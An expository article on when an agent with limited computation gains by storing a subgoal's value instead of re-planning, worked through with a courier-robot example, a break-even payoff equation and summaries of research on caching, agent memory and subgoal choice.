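# When storing a subgoal's value pays for an agent with limited computation

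## Stored values, fresh planning and limited computation

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as an animal or a chess program. Agents also seek subgoals, which are states or conditions that help them reach a further goal. Money is a subgoal for most people, and a charged battery is one for most robots. To act sensibly on a subgoal, an agent needs an estimate of its value. It can calculate one from the present task and a model of the world, which is called fresh planning, or reuse one from earlier computation or experience, which is called a stored or "cached" value. Looking up a stored value takes less time and computing power than fresh planning, but the value may be out of date. How much an agent gains overall by storing a value therefore depends on how often it will reuse the value, how much planning each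 reuse saves, and how much it loses by acting on the value when it is out of date.

### A courier robot

Researchers usually set up such problems as a Markov decision process, which describes an agent's world in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state is the situation at a given moment, an action is a choice open to the agent, and a reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that picks up empty cans. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search, wait, or go home to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

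Each morning, a courier robot's state consists of whether its battery is above half, whether its street map is current, and the day's list of parcels. The robot then chooses whether to charge, whether to update the map, and whether to stay on or shut down for the day. It earns a reward of 1 for every parcel that arrives on time, and a reward of −10 if it runs flat in the street, because a person has to fetch it. There are no other rewards or penalties, so the robot gets no reward for having a full battery.

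The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it chooses well. On a day with 20 parcels, the robot delivers all 20 if its battery starts above half, so the value of that state is 20. If the battery starts below half, suppose the robot has a 70% chance of delivering all 20 and a 30% chance of running flat after ten, which leaves 10 − 10 = 0. The value is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14, so starting above half adds 6. Charging takes an hour and makes two parcels late, so the robot loses 2 to gain 6 and should charge.

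The robot calculated that sum by fresh planning, using today's list to work out how the whole day would go after each of the two possible mornings. It could instead store "battery above half: 6" and, from tomorrow, compare 6 with 2 and drive to the charger without reading the list. On most days this gives the same answer with almost no computation. But suppose that one day the robot has only five parcels, all due by ten o'clock and within two streets of the depot. It can deliver them on a low battery and charge in the afternoon, so fresh planning gives a morning charge a value of zero. If the robot uses the stored value of 6, it charges first and delivers two of the five parcels late.

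Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, draw the same contrast for brains. In what they call caching, a single number summarises a situation's long-run worth. The number does not record which outcome made the situation worth having, so it does not change when that outcome gains or loses value. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give an everyday example in which a commuter whose partner has asked for toilet paper needs a new route home past the shop, but habit supplies only the usual one. A planner with a map can change one street on it and recompute, whereas someone relying on stored values has to relearn them through experience. Both works rest on a long line of experiments on habits in animals and people.

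### Why planning gets expensive

The one-day sum left something out. Tonight's battery level is tomorrow morning's, and an old map that does no harm today may cost parcels on Thursday. So the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + v(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the action brings reward r and leads to the next state s′. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state, averages over the possible outcomes, and keeps the best result. The calculation is difficult because v appears on both sides. To value today's state, the robot has to value every state it might reach tomorrow, and so on to the last day of the plan.

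Three yes-or-no choices a day give eight possible plans for one day, 64 for two days and 8⁷ = 2,097,152 for a week. If each day can also be wet or dry, the week has about 268 million possible paths. Tree search methods branch out from the present state and sample what might follow. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) describes the same kind of growth as their persistent weakness, since the number of samples grows exponentially with the depth of the lookahead in the worst case.

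Planning does not always require exponentially many calculations, though. Without the parcel list, the courier robot has only four states (two battery levels times two conditions of the map). A planner can start from the last day, calculate each state's value once, and reuse those values for the day before. For a week, that takes 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 small calculations. This method already stores values within a single round of planning. It becomes impractical when there are too many states. With 40 addresses that may or may not have a parcel, there are about a trillion possible lists.

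Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's own method partly rescues the idea in large worlds. At each step, the planner draws one common set of possible next states and scores every candidate action against it, instead of growing a separate branch for each. They prove that the number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with depth if the common set overlaps well enough with the states each action would really lead to, values do not change too sharply between similar states and actions, and the candidate actions include some close to the best. How much computation a stored value saves therefore depends a good deal on which planner the agent would otherwise have run.

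A plan can also use a stored value. If the robot plans today in full and uses a stored number for v(s′), the tree stops after one day. It could also plan three days and look up the value of the rest, or stop at any other depth between pure lookup and planning to the end. Even planning to the end can give the wrong answer, because any real search of a big tree has to skip branches. Daw and colleagues model the resulting error as building up with every step of the search.

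### What "bounded" means

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computation, as all real agents do. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that theories of rational choice should fit the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* pairs this proposal with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose someone must bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory of rational choice requires them to act on everything that follows from what they know, so they must compute the digit even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage called this wasteful, but he suspected, without being able to show it, that a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox.

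His worry was understandable, because deciding how long to think also takes time and computation. One way around this is to compare how well whole programs perform. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) defines a program as bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. This comparison already accounts for the time and computation spent on thinking, including deciding how long to think. By that standard, a courier robot that looks up its stored value of 6 every morning can do better than one that plans the week perfectly but doesn't set off until noon.

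The comparison requires measuring planning and parcels in the same unit. Kool and colleagues measure planning by the reward the agent forgoes, since planning takes time and uses mental resources that could have served other tasks. If an extra half hour of planning makes one parcel late, that half hour counts as a loss of 1.

### Means and ends

So far the robot has wanted one thing for its own sake, parcels delivered on time, and other things only because they help achieve it. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that these are different types of thing and that people confuse them mainly when they start to theorise. In his example, a shopper wants chocolate from the supermarket. Getting there requires driving, so the shopper must get into the car, which means opening the door, which takes keys. The shopper pockets the keys, then hears on the radio that an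 earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and takes them out again. Each step was valuable only because it led to the next, so all the steps lost their value at once. The shopper still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza.

Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with an ideal decision-maker that has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't. These are also the expected utilities of the two actions, so he gives her the penicillin. Terminal values, the things valued as ends in themselves, are entries in the utility function. Penicillin has no entry and is valuable only because it makes her survival more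 likely. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would lose that value, but what he ultimately cares about would stay the same. Yudkowsky compares the two kinds of value to integers and floating-point numbers in a programming language that never converts one into the other.

Instrumental values, meaning worth as a means to something else, do not appear in a scheme this simple, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They appear once the agent represents the steps in between. If some state B tends to lead to C however the agent got to B, the agent can first look for a B that yields C and then for an action that yields B. Instrumental value, on this account, is "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans", and the agent should drop it wherever the link from B to C fails. For example, people who need to get into a car don't rip the door off with a steam shovel,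 even though that would count as getting in. For the courier robot, B is a battery above half and C is parcels on time, and on the quiet morning B adds nothing to C.

Reinforcement learning makes the same division, between reward and value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the reward function expresses a person's terminal goals, while the value of a state also includes whatever that state leads to. This division is also why Sutton and Barto tell designers not to reward subgoals. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

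### Rechecked, never rechecked, terminal

Yudkowsky's ideal agent discards a stored value when it stops fitting, but a real agent may not. This leaves three cases that are easy to confuse. Imagine three courier robots. The first keeps its stored value of 6 but looks at the parcel list each morning and plans afresh if the list looks unusual. The second keeps the 6 and never checks whether it still fits. The third has a designer who put the battery into the reward itself, so each morning with the battery above half earns 6, just as a parcel earns 1. Suppose the round then shrinks permanently to the five nearby parcels.

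| Robot | Twenty parcels a day | Five nearby parcels a day | Five nearby parcels, and an engineer makes it plan afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value, rechecked | Charges first | Delivers first | Delivers first |
| Stored value, never rechecked | Charges first | Charges first | Delivers first |
| Terminal value | Charges first | Charges first | Charges first |

Someone who watches only the street sees what is in the first two columns, where the robot that never rechecks looks the same as the robot that wants a full battery for its own sake. They differ only in the last column, where more planning corrects the robot that never rechecks but makes the other better at keeping its battery full, perhaps by avoiding long rounds.

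Inventive behavior also doesn't show whether an agent values a subgoal for its own sake. A robot that plans one day ahead and assigns a stored value of 6 to ending the day with its battery above half may find inventive ways to do that, even if the stored value is a mistaken estimate of how much the charge will help after that day.

Anyone who infers goals from behaviour faces this problem. Lieder and Griffiths note that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health, and her assistant should cook very different dinners in the two cases. They also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can get this systematically wrong. The method assumes that people choose between short sequences of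 events by the reward within them. If people also count what they expect to follow, and the data contain only comparisons between single steps, then even with unlimited data the method recovers the value of each state and labels it reward, so states that are only means to an end are recorded as ends.

That error can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. Marklund and colleagues build a world of three states in a loop: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state and takes a long time to get out. Suppose getting out takes 100 steps on average and the goal gives a reward of 20. Going round the loop then earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. If the agent mistakenly credits the stepping stone with a reward of 1, going round appears to earn about 0.21 a step and staying on the stepping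 stone appears to earn 1. The agent therefore stays there permanently and actually earns −1 a step, the worst result possible. They chose this world because it is so sensitive to the error. The agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. An agent can also stay on a charging dock indefinitely.

Richard Ngo, in *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction...*, calls the distinction between means and ends confused and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll, which one could call "terminal", hardly ever change because they came early and later genes came to depend on them. Ngo suggests that human values build up in the same way, as strategies for serving early values become entrenched and acquire strategies of their own. In his view, it is enough to say which goals have power over which and how easily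 each could be replaced. One reply in the discussion keeps the distinction but grants that some subgoals are "sticky", like employees who are hard to fire. Another defends the distinction by arguing that instrumental goals change when beliefs change and terminal goals do not. For example, a person who eats spinach for their health will stop on learning that it does them no good.

The spinach test works only for a stored value that the agent rechecks, since a value it never rechecks does not respond to beliefs either. Ngo has a point here: if nothing will ever make the unchecked robot plan again, calling its 6 "instrumental" does not help predict what it will do. But stored values do not always harden. As another reply observes, plenty of people work for years at jobs they never grow to love. And the courier robot's reward is stored separately from its table of numbers, so an engineer can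 erase the 6 and see whether planning brings it back.

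## The payoff equation and its break-even point

The courier robot's stored value of 6 saves it a round of planning on most mornings but makes parcels late on a few. Storing the value was worthwhile if the robot's total loss from planning and late parcels, over all the mornings when it has to decide about charging, is smaller with the stored value than without it.

Let n be the expected number of those mornings and c the cost of one round of fresh planning. Without a stored value, the robot spends nc. With one, it pays a lookup cost h each morning to find the number and check that it applies. With probability q, the stored value also causes a harmful decision flip, meaning that the robot takes a worse action than planning would have chosen, and it then loses L on average. Each use therefore costs h + qL. The robot also pays a one-off set-up cost K to store the value and keep room for it.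 The total with a stored value is n(h + qL) + K, and subtracting that from nc gives:

net payoff = n(c − h − qL) − K

The stale loss qL counts a stale value only when it leads to a bad decision. If a charged battery is worth 4 today instead of the stored 6, the robot still gains by giving up 2 to charge, so the stale value does no harm. It does harm only when the true worth is below 2.

The robot also had to plan at least once to get the 6. If it would have planned that morning anyway, that round of planning takes the same computation whether or not the robot stores the value, so n counts only the later mornings. If it worked out the value before needing it, K includes the computation for that round.

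### Published parts and a common unit

The equation combines parts that researchers published separately. In the 1980s, Steven Minton evaluated learned planning rules by weighing the time they saved against the time spent checking whether they applied. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) spreads the resources used to build and maintain a memory over N reuses, then adds the resources used by each query. If two kinds of memory give equally good answers and need no upkeep, the one that takes more resources to build becomes worthwhile once the number of reuses exceeds the extra resources needed to build it divided by the resources it saves per query. Because this rule assumes equal quality, it leaves out the stale loss.

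The closest match to the whole equation comes from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. Their agent, built on a language model, may need a certain fact later. It can keep the fact itself, or keep a pointer to the source and go back when the need arises. Keeping the fact has an upfront cost. Then, with probability p that the need arises, the agent pays a small running cost and risks using the fact wrongly, at a loss L. Suppose the pointer is free and going back always works. Keeping the fact is then at least as good when

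p × (cost of going back − cost of direct use − chance of wrong use × L) − cost of keeping ≥ 0

This is the payoff equation for a single possible use, with p in place of n. Lin and colleagues then spread the upfront cost over many uses. Their full version also allows for the trip back to the source to fail, so only the difference between the two expected losses matters. The same correction applies to the robot, because real planners also make mistakes. When a stored value avoids a mistake, the robot should subtract that gain from qL.

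All the terms must be in the same unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether c − h is positive. *TwinHash* (2026) compares two ways for a language model to resume work on a prompt: fetching its saved intermediate results from a solid-state drive, or computing them again. For a prompt of 848 tokens (the word fragments that such models read), fetching was 1.31 times as fast. For one of 6,447 tokens, recomputing took 0.86 times as long as fetching. But recomputing drew 300 to 400 watts, against an estimated 10 to 15 for fetching, so fetching used far less energy even where it was slower. Recomputing the long prompt therefore suits an operator who is short of time, but fetching suits one who is short of electricity.

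### The robot's break-even point

Suppose, as before, that half an hour of planning makes one parcel late. If we count in hundredths of a late parcel, c = 100. A lookup takes 36 seconds, so h = 2. When the stored value misleads the robot, four parcels are late on average, so L = 400. Building and testing the store takes two and a half hours, so K = 500.

If q is 5%, the stale loss is 20 per use and each reuse nets 100 − 2 − 20 = 78. Six reuses bring in 468, which does not cover the set-up cost. Seven bring in 546, so storing pays from the seventh reuse. In general, the break-even count is the set-up cost divided by the net saving per use:

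break-even n = K / (c − h − qL)

Here the break-even point is 500/78, or about 6.4. The formula works only while the net saving is positive, which requires q to be below (c − h)/L. For the robot, that limit is 98/400, or 24.5%. The limit doesn't depend on n or K, so above 24.5% storing never gives a net saving, however often the subgoal recurs and however little computation it takes to set up the store.

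| Chance of a harmful flip (q) | Net saving per reuse | Storing pays from reuse number | Net payoff after 100 reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 6 | 9,300 |
| 5% | 78 | 7 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 58 | 9 | 5,300 |
| 20% | 18 | 28 | 1,300 |
| 24% | 2 | 251 | −300 |
| 24.5% | 0 | never | −500 |
| 30% | −22 | never | −2,700 |

The break-even count rises slowly at first and then steeply as staleness increases. Raising staleness from 0% to 5% adds one reuse to the count, while raising it from 20% to 24% adds 223. A rough estimate of q is therefore enough for an agent well below the limit, but an agent near it needs a very accurate estimate or a large margin of safety.

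*Many Steps into One* (2026) tested several ways for language-model agents to decide when to reuse a stored solution. Two methods that rely on usage counters gave about 510 and 518 stale answers per 10,000 queries, or roughly 5%. A stricter method, which required a certificate for each stored item, gave about 10, or roughly 0.1%. The rates per reuse were somewhat higher, since not every query used a stored solution. With the robot's other numbers, both rates are well below the limit. With an L of 4,000, the limit would be 2.45%, and only the stricter method would stay below it.

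Measured break-even counts are also less exact than 6.4 suggests. *Librarian Agents* (2026) studied language models that organise a collection of documents before questions about it arrive, and divided the computation used for organising by the number of questions. After an adjustment for accuracy, the curves for a model specially trained to organise and one without that training crossed at 31 questions per collection. The 95% interval ran from 18 to 54, a factor of three, even though the researchers had complete logs of every token.

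The equation also uses one average q for all n uses, although q may rise as reuse goes on. In one test on mathematics problems, *TwinHash* reports that unlimited reuse of stored model answers cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.65. This happened without any change in the world, because the method depended on varied attempts at each problem and reuse kept supplying the same ones. If the courier robot keeps a value for a year instead of a month, it can use the value more times, but its rounds also have more time to change. Recalculating the value at intervals limits the resulting rise in q but requires some extra planning.

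### Why the factors do not simply multiply

Recurrence, computation saved and stale loss all matter, but they should not be multiplied into a single score, because a larger stale loss would raise the score. With ten reuses, a saving of 98 and a stale loss of 20, the score is 19,600. Doubling the stale loss to 40 doubles the score even though the stored value is worse, and a value that never goes stale scores zero.

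Dividing by the stale loss correctly lowers the score as the loss grows, but the score can then never be negative, so an agent cannot use it to decide when to stop storing. Multiplying the saving by 1 − q is also wrong, because it treats a stale use as one that merely fails to save anything. On a stale morning, the robot still saves its 98 but then loses 400. For 100 reuses at q = 30%, the formula gives 100 × 98 × 0.7 = 6,860, when the robot would lose 2,200 even before set-up is counted.

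Recurrence therefore multiplies the net saving, which is the saving minus the stale loss. When the net saving is negative, the most common subgoals are the worst ones to store rather than the best. At q = 30%, the robot loses 720, including set-up, on a subgoal that comes up ten times, and 22,500 on one that comes up a thousand times.

### Storing or re-deriving answers

Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, work out a break-even point for a program that answers questions by logical inference from a set of premises. It can derive an answer afresh each time or store it as an extra premise. Let d be the depth of the derivation, which is the number of inference steps in the longest chain from the premises to the answer. Deriving costs d per access. Storing costs, per access,

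ρℓ/f + d/f + lookup cost

ℓ is the number of bits needed to store the answer, ρ is the weight given to storing one bit relative to one inference step, and f is the expected number of accesses. The middle term is included because the program must derive the answer once before storing it. Multiplying both expressions by f and subtracting gives f(d − lookup cost) − (ρℓ + d), which is the payoff equation with n = f, c = d, K = ρℓ + d and q = 0.

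They prove that the critical frequency, the number of accesses at which storage becomes worthwhile, is of order ρ log(m + d), where m is the number of premises, the logarithm is to base 2, and "of order" means up to a constant factor. An answer can be stored as its derivation, which records the earlier items used at each step. Picking one item out of m + d takes log(m + d) bits, so a typical answer d steps deep takes about d log(m + d) bits to store. Multiplying by ρ gives ρd log(m + d), and dividing by the roughly d steps of computation saved per reuse gives ρ log(m + d). The factor d cancels because deeper answers save more computation per reuse but take up correspondingly more space.

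This example has 1,000 premises and an answer 24 steps deep, with the unknown constants set to one. Since m + d is 1,024, naming an item takes 10 bits and the answer takes 240. If a bit is equivalent to half a step, storage is equivalent to 120 steps and the first derivation adds another 24. If a lookup takes one step, each access saves 23, so storing is worthwhile from the seventh access. The short formula gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is roughly right. With about a million premises, a thousand times as many, naming an item takes 20 bits and storing is worthwhile from the twelfth access, which is less than double the original count.

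The proof assumes that the depth is at least log m and at most some polynomial in m. It also assumes that the shortest step-by-step derivation is about as long as the derivation is deep, which fails for branching proofs with many steps side by side. Finally, it assumes that the answer has no description much shorter than its derivation. Qiu and colleagues give a counterexample, a theory that forms a single long chain. Its thousandth conclusion takes a thousand steps to reach, but "number 1,000" describes it completely.

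A subgoal's value usually resembles the conclusion in that chain. Working out "battery above half: 6" may require simulating a week of mornings, but the result is one number and a label. The storage it needs therefore does not grow with the planning behind it, and storing it can break even much sooner than ρ log(m + d) suggests. The per-access comparison still applies to the robot, but the logarithmic rule probably does not.

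There is no term for a changing world because the stored answers follow logically from the premises. They stay true as long as the premises do, so q is zero. Qiu and colleagues do consider sets of premises with some missing and some false ones added, but they mainly measure how much work it takes to derive an answer, not whether the answer is true. By that measure a false premise can only help, since it may shorten a derivation, and they add a separate penalty to discourage relying on such premises. They list drifting rules and shifting query patterns as future work.

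The omission affects how to read one of their simulations, in which they deleted premises at random and found that a program with stored answers could still answer more queries than one without. This is an advantage if the premises were lost by accident, but if a premise is missing because it stopped being true, the stored answer is stale. Subtracting qL from the saving on each access accounts for this. In the example above, where each access saves 23 steps, storing would never be worthwhile once qL exceeded 23 steps.

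### When stored items compete for space

So far, we have subtracted a fixed amount for storing each value. When the store is full, the amount to subtract is whatever the agent loses by deleting another value. After seven reuses, storing the robot's battery value has produced a net gain of 46. If keeping it meant deleting a map value that would have produced a net gain of 60, the robot would be 14 worse off.

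In Qiu and colleagues' formulation, the program has a fixed number of bits and looks for the set of candidate items, which vary in size, that fits and most reduces the expected depth per query. Checking every set takes too long, so they use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the item with the largest further reduction per bit. They run it from every starting set of up to three items that fits and keep the best result. An existing theorem guarantees that this result achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction.

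The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an item must save at least as much when added to a small store as when added to a larger store that contains everything in the small one. Similar items usually meet this condition. For example, once the robot has stored a value for "battery above half", a value for "battery above 60%" adds little. Items that help only in combination violate the condition. Suppose an answer needs two intermediate results, each ten steps deep, plus one step to combine them. Its depth is 11, because depth counts only the longest chain. Storing either result alone saves nothing, because the other chain is still ten steps deep. Storing both reduces the depth to 1, so the second result saves ten steps only if the first is already stored.

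Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns is an assumption about the workload and suggest checking it on samples. Their definition of depth makes this assumption easy to violate. The greedy method would still find this pair, because it tries every small starting set, but it could overlook an answer that depends on five stored results.

Ranking items by how often the agent uses them is simpler, but it can go wrong in a different way. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that can store only one of two facts. Each is equally likely to be true or false, and the agent needs both equally often. It has to guess the fact it drops, and half its guesses are wrong. It should therefore keep the fact that would be worse to get wrong, which it can't identify by counting uses.

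But better rankings take extra computation. Lin and colleagues prove that choosing by estimated value is sure to beat choosing by frequency if the possible improvement exceeds twice the largest estimation error, plus any shortfall in the search for the best set, plus the payoff lost to the extra computation. Suppose a perfect choice would improve the payoff by 100, the estimates may be off by 30, the search is exact and the extra computation reduces the payoff by 50. The guarantee then requires a possible improvement above 110, so the agent can't be sure that choosing by estimated value is worthwhile.

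### Measuring the payoff directly

Instead of estimating c, h, q and L separately, one can compare later tasks with and without the stored item. *Argus* (2026) defines a "discounted reuse value" in this way. Argus is a system of language-model agents that works on long projects and keeps notes, skills and tests from one task to the next. For the next T tasks, with Rⱼ as the expected loss on task j:

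reuse value = Σⱼ γʲ⁻¹ · [ Rⱼ(without the item) − Rⱼ(with it) ],  j = 1, …, T

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later tasks less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the loss without the item is 10 on every task. With the item, the loss is 6 on the first two tasks and 15 on the third, when the item is stale. The reuse value is 4 + 3.6 − 4.05 = 3.55. A fourth task like the third would lower it to about −0.1, meaning the item did slightly more harm than good. If the losses include the computation used on each task, each bracket measures the same thing as c − h − qL. The computation used for set-up must still be subtracted from the total.

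Measuring the effect of memory properly requires running each task twice, once with memory and once without. The Argus paper instead compares early and later tasks in one long series of software repairs. Average use fell from 2.95 million to 2.33 million tokens per task, and working time fell by 1.27 minutes. The paper calls this comparison observational, and the result depends heavily on which tasks are compared. The final batch was harder and averaged 3.72 million tokens, more than the first. Memory may have helped on those tasks too, but only running them again without it could show that.

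*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* measures the effect of a whole memory, rather than a single item, by comparing a model with accumulated memory to one whose memory had been reset. Both answered the same 50 questions. After 64 training conversations, the memory raised the score by about 3 percentage points, but it lowered the score by about 10 points after 128 conversations and by almost 12 after 256. A memory's payoff can therefore turn from positive to negative as the memory grows. The test does not separate the harm caused by stale entries from harm with other causes, such as useful notes becoming harder to find.

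An engineer could run the same kind of test on the courier robot by replaying each morning in a simulator, once with the stored 6 and once without it. With the numbers above, most mornings would show a gain of 98 and about one in twenty a loss of 302, so a few dozen mornings would usually be enough to tell whether storing the value helps. Rare disasters are much harder to detect. If the stored value misled the robot only once in 200 mornings but caused a loss of 40,000 when it did, the robot would lose an average of 102 per use. A trial of 25 mornings would still have an 88% chance of showing only gains.

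## Estimating how often a subgoal recurs

With a 5% chance of a harmful flip, the courier robot's stored battery value pays from the seventh reuse, so the robot needs to know whether it can expect seven. Estimating that number, n, requires a task distribution, which is the set of tasks the robot may face with the probability of each, and a horizon, which is how long the robot will keep the value. If pₜ is the probability that task t calls for the stored value, then over a horizon of H tasks

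n = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_H

Suppose the robot must decide about charging on 40% of mornings and will work in the same district for another 250 mornings. Then n = 0.4 × 250 = 100. If there is also a 1% chance each day that the operator reassigns the robot and erases its stored values, n falls to about 36.

The robot needs only the expected number of reuses. If the other terms stay the same, an even chance of 0 or 200 reuses has the same expected benefit as 100 guaranteed reuses.

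### How broadly to describe the subgoal

Counting uses also requires deciding which situations involve the same subgoal. The robot could store the value under "battery above half in the morning" or under "have energy", which would also cover stopping to charge at midday. If there are 100 midday decisions within the horizon as well as the 100 morning ones, the broader description doubles n. But by noon the robot has usually delivered half its parcels, so charging is often not worth the delay. If the stored value causes a harmful flip in 5% of morning decisions and 35% of midday ones, the broader description raises the average rate from 5% to 20%.

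The robot could also describe the subgoal more narrowly and store a separate morning value for each weekday. Suppose that lowers the rate of harmful flips to 2% but requires five set-ups. With the same costs as before, the three options compare as follows:

| What the robot stores | Uses (n) | Harmful flips (q) | Set-up cost (K) | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morning value for each weekday | 100 | 2% | 2,500 | 6,500 |
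| One morning value | 100 | 5% | 500 | 7,300 |
| One value for "have energy" | 200 | 20% | 500 | 3,100 |

Since 20% is below the limit of 24.5%, "have energy" still gives a net gain. But each midday use loses 42 on average, so the robot would do better without them. Before broadening a description, an agent should check the rate of harmful flips among the cases it would add, because that rate can be high even when the overall average is low.

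Engineers face the same choice with semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse one when its similarity score for a new question passes a threshold. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that about a third of web searches and chat requests repeat or resemble earlier ones. Lowering the threshold produces more reuse, but typically a smaller share of the reused answers is correct. The paper averages that share over every level of reuse, from almost none to all queries. A perfect matcher would score about 0.81 on the paper's test, because more than half the queries had no correct match. The best system tested scored 0.445. An engineer who raises n by lowering the threshold therefore has to measure q again.

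However, an imperfect match does not always do harm. *KGCache* (2026) describes a system that answers questions using facts from a database and reuses the facts it fetched for similar questions. On one of two question sets, the reused facts only partly overlapped with those a new search would have fetched, at every threshold that produced any reuse. At the strict thresholds chosen for the final system, answer quality still stayed within 1.2 percentage points of its level without reuse. Strict thresholds also limit how many reuses can go wrong, so this result is weak evidence about looser ones.

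An agent can also store something general and adapt it for each use. The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) removes names and numbers from a plan that worked and files the rest under a keyword. When a new task matches the keyword, a small language model fills in the details. This raises n, but adapting the plan adds to h, the computation each lookup takes.

People also tend to choose a middle level of detail when it suits their goals. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, asked 70 people to work out the causal rules connecting flasks in an alchemy game. At each step, participants chose coarse, medium or fine readings. Finer readings were noisier, and medium ones were just detailed enough for the goals. Participants chose medium readings 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and the medium share rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. People who chose medium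 readings more often also reached more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and does not show that choosing medium readings caused them to reach more goals.

### Choosing subgoals for a whole set of tasks

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) use a model with three nested levels to work out which subgoals are best for a whole distribution of tasks. In their example, someone leaving work for the post office first heads for a familiar café, because the route from there is easier to plan.

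At the lowest level, action-level planning, a search algorithm finds a route from a state s to a subgoal z. Its value counts both the length of the route and the time spent planning it:

R(s, z) = average of [ −(length of route) − (planning time) ]

The next level, subtask-level planning, chooses a sequence of subgoals. If Z is the set of available subgoals and g is the final goal, the value of being in state s is

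V_Z(s, g) = max [ R(s, z) + V_Z(z, g) ], over every z in Z and z = g

with V_Z(g, g) = 0. Because g is always among the options, the agent can also plan straight to the goal. The top level, task decomposition, chooses the set Z itself. The agent uses the same set for every task, so the value of the set is an average over tasks:

V(Z) = Σ p(s₀, g) · V_Z(s₀, g)

Here p(s₀, g) is the probability of a task that starts at s₀ and ends at g. This average accounts for recurrence because a subgoal that saves planning on many tasks raises it more than one that saves the same amount per task on only a few.

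Suppose the courier robot serves three addresses north of a river and three south of it, with one bridge. On each side, direct streets connect every address to the others and to the bridge. Of the 30 possible trips from one address to another, 18 cross the river. If all trips are equally likely, "reach the bridge" is a subgoal on 60% of trips. If the dispatcher instead assigns trips so that 90% start and end on the same side, that falls to 10%, although the map is the same.

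The bridge has high betweenness centrality, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest routes between other states. Correa and colleagues compared this measure with their model on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight states, treating every pair of start and goal as equally likely. One of the search algorithms they tried was iterative deepening, which searches one step ahead, then two, and so on until it finds the goal. With that algorithm, the subgoals with the highest value in the model tended to have high betweenness centrality. The researchers know of no proof that connects this measure to the model's values.

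They then tested the model on 806 people, using 30 of the networks. Each person made 30 long trips around one network and then answered questions such as which location they would set as a subgoal for a given trip. Betweenness centrality matched their answers best. For the question that asked directly about subgoals, it scored 5,598 on a statistic that measures improvement over random guessing, compared with 5,183 for the model with iterative deepening and 3,223 for a count of how often the person had visited each state.

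People often pass through central states, so visit counts are normally hard to separate from centrality. Correa and colleagues therefore added short trips between neighbouring states to even out the visits. These trips need almost no planning, which may be why the extra visits did little to make a state a good subgoal. For the same reason, an agent estimating n should count only the occasions when it would otherwise have to plan, not every visit to the state.

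The experiment relied mainly on what people reported, and their reports were only loosely related to their earlier routes. When several routes were equally short, people had taken one that fitted their reported subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The model plans each task separately, without reusing earlier solutions. The study therefore supports the idea that people choose subgoals that help across many tasks, but it does not test whether they store the values of those subgoals. A follow-up, *Structurally guided task decomposition in spatial navigation tasks* (2023), added spatial distance to the model and predicted most participants' choices between two paths through a maze.

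Some subgoals make planning harder. Correa and colleagues give the example of a grid, where setting the midpoint of the route as a subgoal speeds up systematic search but slows down random search, because a random walk can reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. If ten places are all directly connected, a random walk takes nine steps on average to find a particular one, so going through a subgoal first doubles the average to 18. Using the subgoal would slow the agent down even if it came up on every trip.

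In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) found a similar effect in a simulated agent learning its way through a set of rooms. Ready-made routines for reaching doorways helped it learn faster, but routines for reaching corners made it learn more slowly than it did with no routines.

### Predicting future use from past use

These models assume that the agent knows its task distribution, but a real agent usually has to estimate it. The rational analysis of memory, a theory from cognitive science, treats human memory as a solution to this problem. Memory has limited room and retrieval takes effort, so the easiest items to recall should be those with the highest need probability, the chance that the person will need them.

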